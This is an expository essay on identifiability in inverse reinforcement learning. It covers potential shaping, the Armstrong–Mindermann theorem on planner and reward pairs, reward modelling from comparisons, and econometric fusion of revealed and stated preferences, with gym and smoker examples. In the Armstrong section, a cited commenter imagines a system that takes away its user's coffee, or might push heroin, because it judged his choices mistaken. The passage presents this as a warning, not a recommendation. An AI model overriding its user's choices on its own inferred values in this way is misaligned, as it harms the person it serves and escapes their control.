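# Whether human self-reports can identify a reward function that behaviour leaves open

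## What behaviour leaves open and what people can report

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do. It assumes that the person's choices serve some goal and works back from a record of those choices to a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number representing how much the person values it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. By then, economists had spent more than a decade estimating closely related models, which they called dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest real-world application they know of, researchers used Google Maps data to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality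 by 16 to 24 per cent.

Ng and Russell recognised that many different reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, a problem that has occupied the field since. A system can therefore predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what the person wants, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. An obvious remedy is to ask people, who can compare two outcomes, rate an experience, or say what they want, believe and regret. Whether such self-reports can identify the right reward depends on what behaviour has left open and on how people's answers relate to what they value.

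### Rewards, policies and action values

The models divide life into steps. At each step the person is in a state s, such as being at home, and takes an action a, such as staying in. The action earns a reward r(s,a), and the person then moves to a next state s′ according to fixed transition probabilities. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes behaviour.

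Later rewards count for less. The model multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by β², and so on. With β = 0.5, ten points at the next step are worth five now. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the person can expect from there on, and the value of an action adds what it pays at once to what it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s′)]

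where E averages over the possible next states.

Real people do not take the best action every time. The usual model of their choices is the softmax rule,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

with the sum running over all actions b open to the person in that state. The scale parameter σ governs how closely choices follow value. Near zero, the person almost always takes the best action; at very large values the choice is close to a coin toss. Divide the probabilities of two actions, take logarithms, and the sum drops out:

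σ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

A policy reveals only the differences between the values of actions. If someone goes to the gym on three evenings out of four, the value of going exceeds the value of staying home by about 1.1σ. We can't tell from this how high either value is, or how much of the value of going comes from the trip itself rather than from what follows.

Econometricians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value. It is partially identified when they rule out some values but leave more than one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives the size of the set of reward functions that remain possible for a softmax policy. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With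 n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent constraints. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

The rewards that fit all belong to one family:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here h is any function that gives a number to each state. Researchers call the change from r to r′ potential shaping. It adds a bonus when the person arrives in a state and subtracts it when they act from there, so along any path the bonuses cancel, except for the −h(s) at the start. Every action value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the differences between them, on which choice depends, do not change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof of this and credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the converse: two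 rewards that lead to the same softmax policy must differ by potential shaping. Behaviour also leaves open the reward for any state and action that the person never reaches, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its version of the result.

### A trip to the gym

Suppose a person is always either at home or at the gym and has a discount factor of β = 0.5. At home they can stay, which is worth 0, or go to the gym, which is worth −1 because the journey is tedious. At the gym, their only action is to finish the session and return home, which is worth +3. This report calls these values the hard-trip reward. If the person goes at every opportunity, going has an action value of 2/3 and staying in for one more evening has an action value of 1/3, so they go.

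Shaping with h(gym) = 2 and h(home) = 0 gives a second reward function, the easy-trip reward. Staying is still worth 0. Going is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 0, and returning is worth 3 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 1. Under this reward, the journey is no longer unpleasant and the session is much less pleasant. The action values at home are again 2/3 for going and 1/3 for staying. A softmax chooser with a scale parameter of 1 sets out on 53 per cent of evenings under either reward, so no record of those evenings, however long, can distinguish between the two.

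As long as the trip works the same way, the difference between the two rewards has no practical effect. A system with the wrong reward predicts the person perfectly, and a machine choosing for the person would make the same choices with either reward.

Suppose the bus service deteriorates, so that setting out now gets the person to the gym one time in five and otherwise leaves them at home. Under the hard-trip reward, an attempt carries a penalty of 1 and an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3, so the person should stay in. Under the easy-trip reward, an attempt carries no penalty and might lead to a reward, so the person should go. The softmax chooser would set out on 32 per cent of evenings under the hard-trip reward and 51 per cent under the easy-trip reward.

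The error comes from reusing a number from the old conditions. The easy-trip figure of 0 for going includes a bonus of 0.5 × 2, which assumes the person is certain to reach the gym. With the bad bus, the average bonus is only a fifth of that, so going would be worth −0.8 and staying in would again be best. Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping is harmless in every environment if the bonus depends on the state the person actually reaches. It causes harm when a learner builds the average bonus under one set of transition probabilities into an action's reward and then uses that reward under another set.

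Economists face this problem whenever they use preferences estimated under one policy to forecast behaviour under another. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been high for so long that past data offer little guide to the effect of a cut. A team led by Gillingham estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. In a cruder example from robotics, a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of its legs, because the signal it had learned from reflected how its original body moved. A method that tried to remove the shaping part of the signal let the robot develop a new crawling gait. However, the proof behind that method covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone.

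### Choosing a reward by assumption

Econometricians can single out one reward function from the family that fits the behaviour by assuming the reward of one action, the normalising action, in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Once the normalising action's reward is known in every state, the probability of choosing it gives an equation for each state's value, and all the other rewards follow.

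Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". In the gym example, suppose staying at home and returning from the gym both have reward 0. The only reward function that then fits gives going a reward of +0.5, so the person seems to enjoy the bus and get nothing out of the exercise. This fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong forecast when the bus service deteriorates. Kang's description holds for behaviour in the environment where the data came from, but Rawat and Rust are right if the aim is to learn what the person values or to predict what they will do next year.

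Sometimes the assumption used to pick one reward function is believable. In a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction in instalments, readers could always quit, and a payoff of zero for having quit is hard to dispute. Some forecasts are also the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so making them doesn't require choosing one. But these are facts about particular settings, and researchers have to justify them on grounds other than the behavioural data.

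### Four ambiguities, and what other environments can remove

Shaping is only one reason a person's choices don't fully reveal what they want. A learner may also not know the units of reward, what the person believes, or which of their choices are mistakes. The standard behavioural way to reduce ambiguity is to observe the same person in several environments, which works well for shaping but poorly for the other problems.

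Observing choices cannot settle the units of a reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it everywhere, changes no optimal choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under softmax choice, a person's consistency depends only on the ratio of reward differences to the noise level σ. Someone who picks the gym nine times in ten may therefore care about it a great deal, or may care only a little but choose consistently. Cao and colleagues can recover the scale of rewards because they take σ as given. The missing units hardly matter for advising one person, but they matter a good deal for weighing one person's wants against another's.

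The results are much more encouraging for the ambiguity that shaping creates. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which the person chooses between pairs of states. Then, for each remaining state, the person chooses between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds by repeated halving to locate the state's reward on the scale between those two. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the person never chooses badly.

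In the more restricted setting, the experimenter can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always heads for square x may value only x, or may also value square y a little. Moving the walls can reveal that it prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is within four. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the best square was worth 10, a search covered 100 random mazes and ten settings of the estimation method. The best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 points on the square where it was least accurate.

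Cao and colleagues show that two environments are enough to fix the reward up to a constant, even without such freedom. Actions must have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments, as they do with the good bus and the bad bus. The gym model has three unknown rewards, and how often the person sets out under each bus service gives one constraint on them, so the two services together leave only the constant undetermined. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The theorem requires the reward to be the same in both environments, whether the data come from one person in two settings or from two people assumed to want the same things. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour become large errors in the inferred reward.

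Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that researchers can test the condition by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. They also found a class of cases in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. For example, the person in the gym example might also like sunshine. Nothing they do affects the weather, so this preference adds the same amount to the expected value of every action and never affects their choices. Missing the preference does not harm forecasts of their behaviour as long as nobody can control the weather, but it would mislead a system that had to judge how well the person's life was going. Asking the person whether they like sunshine would immediately provide the information that their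 behaviour cannot.

Beliefs are a harder problem because the results on several environments assume that the person knows how each environment works, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Suppose someone keeps setting out for the gym after the bus service has become very unreliable. They may not mind the journey, as the easy-trip reward implies, or they may hate it and not have noticed how bad the service has become. Observing them in a new environment doesn't remove the ambiguity, because their beliefs about that environment are also unknown. If the reward is beyond dispute, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players which assumes that a server wants to win the game and infers what servers believe about where to aim. The reward is rarely so clear outside sport, but economists have also tried surveys that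 ask about beliefs directly.

The last ambiguity is whether a choice was a mistake, and it arises on a small scale even within the softmax rule. In the econometric reading, people always take the action that is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer cannot see their passing reasons. Machine learning often derives the same formula by assuming that people value variety in their own behaviour. Kang proves that these two accounts fit any data equally well. A Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 treats departures from the best action as errors. One unusual evening at home can therefore be explained as a passing preference, a taste for variety or an error. Systematic mistakes create a larger ambiguity. A person who never goes to the gym may dislike it, or may put it off every night and regret it, and an impossibility theorem for irrational agents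 rules out telling these apart from behaviour alone.

### What people can report

Self-reports cover anything a person says about what they want, like, believe or regret, including choices between hypothetical options. One advantage they have over behaviour is that an interviewer can describe two squares in a maze, even ones the person has never visited, and ask which they prefer. Amin and Singh's experimenter has to build a maze to learn how someone ranks the two squares.

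| Kind of report | A question for the gym-goer | Ambiguity it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between hypothetical options | Would you take the bus ride if it led nowhere, or stay in? | Shaping |
| Comparison of two outcomes | Which of these two evenings was better? | Shaping |
| Rating | How pleasant is the journey, if 0 is neutral? | Shaping; possibly the constant and the scale |
| Statement of belief | How often does the bus get you there? | Beliefs against wants |
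| Statement of a want | Would you like to go more often than you do? | Mistakes against wants |
| Statement of regret | Do you wish you had gone last night? | Mistakes or beliefs against wants |

Asking the gym-goer whether the journey itself is unpleasant would distinguish the hard-trip reward from the easy-trip reward, but it would not identify the exact reward. If h(home) is 0, the journey is worth −1 + 0.5h(gym), and every value of h(gym) fits the person's behaviour. The answer "yes, worse than an evening at home" rules out values of h(gym) of 2 and above but leaves all lower values possible, so it only partially identifies the reward. Identifying a single value would require a number in the same units as the reward.

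The interviewer can draw a conclusion from even the plain yes only by assuming a reporting model, which links a person's reward function to the answers they give. The interviewer has to assume that the person is talking about the bus rather than the whole outing, and that "unpleasant" means worth less than staying in. If either assumption is wrong, the interviewer can choose the wrong half of the line.

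### Learning a reward from comparisons

Comparisons have become the most widely used of these reports in machine learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues explained the motive for using them in 2017. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but it doesn't specify what the reward should be for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Most people would struggle to write down a suitable reward function, but they can watch two attempts and point to the better one.

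Reward modelling turns such judgements into a reward function. The usual reporting model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]/σ))

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards for the steps in A. The curve is logistic. Equal sums give an even chance, and as A's lead grows the probability climbs towards one. This is the softmax rule again, with two options and with summed reward in the place of action value. Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

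Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model to train a system. The system produces pairs of outputs, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two replies to the same request. People pick the output they prefer from each pair, and the developers fit the reward model to these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for straying far from the system's earlier behaviour, because the reward model's scores are least reliable on outputs unlike any that people have judged. In many versions, the developers collect comparisons of the new outputs and repeat the process.

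In the gym example, the formula can distinguish the two rewards that behaviour could not. Suppose the person compares two one-step clips, one of setting out and one of staying in, with σ at 1. Under the hard-trip reward, they should prefer the clip of setting out 27 per cent of the time, and under the easy-trip reward, 50 per cent. But these predictions require the person to judge only the step shown. If they also give the clip credit for the gym session that follows, they are reporting action values, which are the same under both rewards.

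Units are a problem here too. Developers commonly set σ to 1, which measures reward relative to the rater's own inconsistency, so a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can leave identical records. The formula also uses only differences in reward, so a reward model can add the same amount to the reward of every reply to one request without changing any predicted judgement. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons between those replies whether the request went well or badly overall.

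According to *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to identify the reward, because the paths available there may vary only some of the features that people care about. The paper illustrates this with two grid worlds that have the same features but different layouts. Feedback from one layout yields a reward that works in both, but some rewards that fit all the feedback from the other fail when the layout changes.

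## The case that a report is only more behaviour

A sceptic can argue that self-reports do not provide a different kind of evidence from behaviour, because speaking is also behaviour. An observer who does not know why someone takes the bus to the gym does not know why they complain about the bus either, and has to explain both in the same way. The main support for this argument is a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

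### A person as a planner and a reward

The results on potential shaping assume that the observer knows how people turn wants into actions, either by choosing optimally or by the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, as well as their forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs. The softmax rule is one planner, and a rule that always picks the worst available action is another.

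They then assume the learner knows how the environment works and knows the person's policy π completely, so it can predict what the person will do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The learner has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, so every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that a record of daily gym visits fits a love of exercise and also, with a different planner, a hatred of it. Potential shaping left one number free for each state, whereas here every number in the reward function is free. Watching the person in more environments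 does not help, because a planner can return whatever the person does in each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be.

A machine can't protect the person by acting cautiously either. Its regret is the gap between the reward the person would get from the best policy and the reward they get from the machine's policy. Whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the machine has to choose once between two options, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. If it picks one outright, its regret may be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

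### Why simple explanations do not help

Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, but this preference does little to exclude absurd explanations such as a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. They construct three absurd pairs of planner and reward function that are always close to the simplest available.

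Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes every day. The indifferent pair combines a planner that returns his policy regardless of reward with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account he buys cigarettes without wanting anything. The greedy pair combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that assigns 1 to the action his policy prescribes and 0 to any other. On this account he is perfectly rational, and his only desire is to do exactly what he does. In the anti-greedy pair, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns −1 to the prescribed action and 0 to any other. On this account he always does the worst thing he could do by the standard of his own reward function.

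These three absurd pairs are simple because they are easy to build from any other compatible pair. Given a program for a compatible pair, one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three. If these extra instructions together have a length of at most c, the shortest program for each absurd pair is at most c longer than the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair.

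A similar construction works on whatever pair is correct. Define the negative of a planner by

−p(R) = p(−R)

so that the negated planner reverses the reward function before using it. Applying −p to −R reverses the reward twice, which gives p(R) again, and so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. The two programs differ by a couple of minus signs. For every account of what the smoker wants there is another, almost equally short, in which he wants the opposite and pursues it backwards.

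Other measures of simplicity work little better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated planners still allows the greedy pair, and penalising only complicated rewards still allows the indifferent one. A rule that planner and reward must be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest would satisfy it.

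### Proof and conjecture

So far Armstrong and Mindermann have shown only that absurd pairs are among the simplest. A learner that prefers simplicity could still find the right pair if it were clearly simpler than the rest. They therefore also claim that any reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the simplest possible pair. They call this claim a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

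One argument is that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function must contain more detail than the greedy pair. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify its size, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and has to do the same for every other bias in every situation. The greedy pair needs none of this, because it counts nothing as a mistake. A further argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

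The conjecture does not follow from these arguments, because they show only that a reasonable pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If people do act by pursuing certain wants in certain flawed ways, then a description of those wants and flaws might be that shortest program, even if it is long. The three absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since each has to contain the policy.

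Another difficulty is that explanations that are "almost equally short" can differ greatly in probability. Under the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's chances, so a negated pair that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its referees' reports. One referee of the submitted draft made the related point that the constant could be large, and that the number of explanations within that distance of the simplest grows exponentially with it. The referee first found the claim about complexity unjustified, then accepted the authors' explanation.

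Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program. A preference for simplicity would then select the correct pair. They exclude such languages by requiring that the conversion steps be short, but nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. This dependence also weakens the objection about the 20 extra bits, because the choice of language determines which of two opposite pairs needs the minus signs.

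Physical theories can also be impossible to tell apart by observation. In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favour Einstein's theory over the angels, but this makes no practical difference, since engineers could use either. Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour likewise keep the same relative probability however much data arrives, but a machine that maximises one will act very differently from a machine that maximises the other. A reader of the post gave the example of a system that decides its user drinks coffee only through weakness and takes the coffee away. By the same reasoning, the system could decide that the user's failure to try heroin is a mistake.

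### From actions to answers

The theorem applies to any kind of action, including speaking, writing and ticking a box. Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* also treats speech as behaviour, discussing systems that observe what a user "says and does" and infer what the user wants. He imagines giving such a system unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. A question is an observation, so the table includes the person's replies to everything anyone could ask, in any order. Christiano thinks that using this table to find even a reasonable approximation to what the person wants remains a wide-open problem.

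For example, the smoker buys cigarettes every day and says he wants to stop. He may be rational and insincere, in which case a day of smoking is worth 1 to him, a day without is worth −1, and saying he wants to stop is worth 0.5 because it ends the lecture from his family. Or he may be sincere and weak-willed, in which case a day of smoking is worth −1 and a day without is worth 1, and he reports these values truthfully but gives in to the craving in the shop. Each reading also has a negative, which reverses both his rewards and the way he acts on them, and so predicts the same behaviour.

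| Reading | Smoking is worth | Why he buys | Why he says he wants to stop | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and insincere | 1 | It is his best option | It ends the lecture, which he wants | Supply cigarettes |
| Its negative | −1 | He picks his worst option | It ends the lecture, which he wants to continue | Help him stop, and keep lecturing |
| Sincere and weak-willed | −1 | The craving wins | It is true | Help him stop |
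| Its negative | 1 | The craving wins, and happens to get him what he wants | He states the reverse of what he wants | Supply cigarettes |

All four readings predict the same purchases and the same words. If someone asks the smoker whether he really means it, he says yes, and the answer is either true or another way to end the lecture. Suppose a doctor then privately offers him a treatment that removes the craving, and he accepts. A wish to end the lecture can't explain this, so the rational and insincere reading fails in its original form. But a reward function that favours smoking can still fit if it is paired with a new planner that makes him go through with anything he has said he wants. Each new answer rules out some planners but no reward functions.

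The reporting model is part of the planner, so if we allow every possible planner, we also allow every possible reporting model. In that case, the gym-goer's complaint about the journey doesn't rule out any reward function.

Adding a lie detector is not enough either. In another post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a system to recognise lies and half-truths from labelled examples. People would have to supply the labels, and each label is another statement that may be false or mistaken. If the labellers and the speakers are different people, the system learns what the labellers think of the speakers.

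Christiano also argues that better prediction will not solve the problem. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate model of the smoker only lets a machine imitate him, including his smoking. To do better than him, the machine must discard some of his behaviour, and the model's accuracy does not show which parts. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that a crude model of error has worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that one would work for designing a city or running a company.

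### Asking people where they go wrong

The smoker might supply the error model himself by saying that he is weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann consider using people's assessments of their own rationality but reject the idea, for reasons unrelated to their theorem. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. People's judgements of their own values also shift with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. The smoker's account of his willpower would therefore depend partly on his culture, his past and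 how the interviewer raised the subject.

This is good evidence that such assessments are unreliable, but unreliable assessments can still be right more often than not. Unreliability is a much weaker objection than the theorem, which would apply even to someone whose answers never varied.

### Two ways to play the same hand

An appendix to the paper describes a case in which something other than behaviour could settle what a person wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

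The paper gives two short programs that could have produced the call. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would see that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. The theorem does not rule out this inference, because it is about policies, and two programs with the same policy can work differently.

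The reader of the program can make the inference only by trusting that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, and the paper leaves open how anyone would supply them.

Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that we can tell whether Alice loves Bob or wants money only because we already interpret other people through shared assumptions about how humans work. Armstrong agrees that we could normally settle the question by watching how Alice responds when Bob flirts or what she does after glimpsing his cards, or by listening to what she confesses to her closest friends. But he argues that an agent could love Bob and yet behave in every situation, confessions included, exactly like someone who wants money, though it would not be recognisably human. He concludes that the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice",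 and proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use on each other and giving them to the machine.

One commenter objected that those assumptions are no easier to identify from behaviour than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was impossible. He proposed defining the raw material of preferences by what happens in the brain, where people build mental models of situations and mark some outcomes as better than others. The commenter replied that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such marks within ten years. It would also be unclear which marks count, since Alice's model of Bob includes his likes and dislikes as well as her own. The commenter still considered this the most promising approach to learning what people value.

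### Which planners to allow

The theorem is powerful because it allows every planner, including ones that ignore the reward function. Under an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, readers pressed Armstrong on whether a few sensible restrictions would remove most of the trouble. One said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and thought this was enough to reject a reward function on which he wanted the injury. Armstrong replied that rejecting any single reward function is easy, taking at most one bit of information. But a great many others would remain, often simpler than the right one, and a designer who tried to exclude them all would end up specifying the right one by hand. The knife example also relies on the assumption that not stabbing himself wasn't a mistake.

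Another reader suggested requiring that the reward function be simple and that the person be much better than random at achieving it. These conditions rule out the indifferent pair, because nobody can do better than random at a reward of zero. They also rule out the greedy pair, because its reward function is as complicated as the whole policy, and the negated pair, because a person who is good at pursuing R is bad at pursuing −R. But the reader who proposed the conditions noticed that they tend to pick out things people pursue only as a means to something else. Another participant doubted that anyone could state the second condition safely, since people may, without knowing it, be making the future worse by their own standards than random action would.

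Even if we accept both conditions, they do not settle the case of the smoker. When applied to his life as a whole, they rule out the two negated readings. But he could still be either rational and insincere or sincere and weak-willed, because on both readings his wants are simple and he gets through most of the day far better than chance. The strange planners are the easiest to exclude, and the remaining question is one his family might already disagree about.

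### What an assumption about honesty adds

To learn what people want, Armstrong and Mindermann call for normative assumptions, which are claims about a person's rewards or mistakes that no observation could establish. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong discusses one in his posts, that stated regret is accurate. Another is that what people say about their wants is roughly true when they speak in private and have nothing to gain. The theorem therefore does not count against using self-reports together with such assumptions.

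Suppose the smoker still says that he wants to stop when he meets those conditions. If we assume such statements are true, the two readings on which he would rather smoke are false. That leaves the sincere, weak-willed reading and the negative of the rational one. On both, a day without cigarettes is better for him than a day with them, so the assumption has partially identified his reward function. A machine could act on this result without identifying which of the two planners is his, but the result would not show how much he wants to stop or whether the machine should keep up the lectures. If we also assume that he is better than random at getting what he wants, only the sincere, weak-willed reading remains.

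People share assumptions that are more specific than a general trust in what others say. *Normative assumptions* describes three variants of the anchoring experiment. In the first, a random number changes what people will pay. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them and the price shifts in the same way. In the third, the seller does so while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the first response a bias, the third perfectly rational and the second somewhere in between, although the change in price could be identical. He takes this to show that judgements of rationality are mostly judgements about what ought not to matter. He also grants that people's values and the stories they tell about themselves are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

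The theorem shows that no record of a person's actions and words, however long, can identify their reward function without an assumption about how the person produces those actions and words. With such an assumption, identification may be possible. If the smoker's private statements are true, they show that he would be better off without cigarettes, but more statements from him could not prove that they are true.

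## The case that reports are a second measurement of the same preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves every reward function possible because it places no limits on how a person turns wants into actions and answers. Econometricians who work with surveys place strict limits on this by assuming that someone weighs price against comfort in the same way when buying a car and when answering a question about cars. The answers may be noisier than the purchases and may contain a few biases that the researcher can name and model. On this assumption, a survey is a second measurement of the preferences that produced the purchases, and it can be used to estimate weights that the purchases leave open.

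Economists call evidence from actual choices "revealed preferences" and evidence from choices between hypothetical options "stated preferences". They usually model both with the softmax rule, which they call the logit model. A one-off purchase has no later steps to consider, so an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

### Price and quality

Suppose shoppers choose between versions of a product. A version with quality q and price p is worth bq − ap to them, where b is the quality weight and a is the price weight. In this market, a version that costs one unit more is always one unit better, so its value is higher by b − a. If shoppers choose the more expensive of two versions one unit apart 62 per cent of the time, then b − a = 0.5 with the scale parameter set to 1. Weights of a = 0.5 and b = 1 fit the sales, and so do a = 1.5 and b = 2, or a = 10 and b = 10.5. More sales of the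 same kind would not determine a and b separately, because no shopper chooses between two versions of equal quality at different prices.

Researchers can offer shoppers that choice in a survey. Suppose they vary price and quality separately and estimate a quality weight of 2 and a price weight of 1. These numbers are on the survey's own scale, since people may answer more or less consistently than they shop. If μ is the factor that converts market weights into survey weights, then

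μb = 2, μa = 1, b − a = 0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives μ(b − a) = 1. So μ = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 1. We get the ratio of the two weights from the survey and their size from the market.

This calculation assumes that price matters as much to people in the survey as in the shop. Economists often suspect that it matters less in the survey, because nobody answering has to pay. Suppose the price weight in the answers is only two thirds of the true one. Then μ × (2/3)a = 1, which makes μa = 1.5 and μ(b − a) = 0.5. Now μ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 2. Both pairs of weights fit the same sales and answers perfectly, but they give very different forecasts. Suppose a version has half the sales against one rival and its maker raises the price by one unit without improving it. Its share falls to 38 per cent if a = 0.5 and to 18 per cent if a = 1.5.

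The researchers can't detect the error, because they have three equations for three unknowns and no further equation to serve as a check. A third feature would provide one. Suppose warranties vary independently of price in the market, and sales show a warranty weight of 1. If the survey shares the market's weights, μ is 2 and the survey weight on warranties should also be 2. If the researchers find 1 instead, they know that something is wrong, but not whether people understated the price weight by a third, which would make μ equal to 1, or understated the warranty weight by half, which would leave μ at 2. A weight of 2 would not be conclusive either, since people might understate price and exaggerate warranties by amounts that cancel. Only a distortion that multiplies every weight by the same factor is harmless, because it changes only the estimate of μ.

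### Fitting both sources at once

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a general method in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They applied it to commuters' choice of transport and concluded that stated intentions predict behaviour if researchers correct for the biases and errors in them. A year later, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada set out the equations in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* and used them to forecast demand for better trains.

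The method gives each option a value in each setting:

market: V = βx + αw
survey: V = βx + γz

The features x, such as time and cost, have the same weights β in both settings. The features w affect only actual choices. The terms in z appear only in the survey and cover both its biases and any new service that it describes. The softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities in both settings, but the survey version multiplies each value by μ:

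P(i in the survey) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σ exp(μVⱼ)

Each source has its own scale parameter, but researchers can estimate only the ratio of the two, so they set the market parameter to 1 and estimate the parameter for the answers, μ. If the answers are noisier than the market choices, μ lies between 0 and 1.

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model gives, under those weights, to the choices people actually made. Researchers take the logarithm of the likelihood for each source, add the two, and look for the weights that make the total as large as possible:

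log L = log L(market; α, β) + log L(survey; β, γ, μ)

β appears in both terms, so it has to fit both sources at once. To forecast behaviour, the researchers use the market equation and add the survey's weight for the new service.

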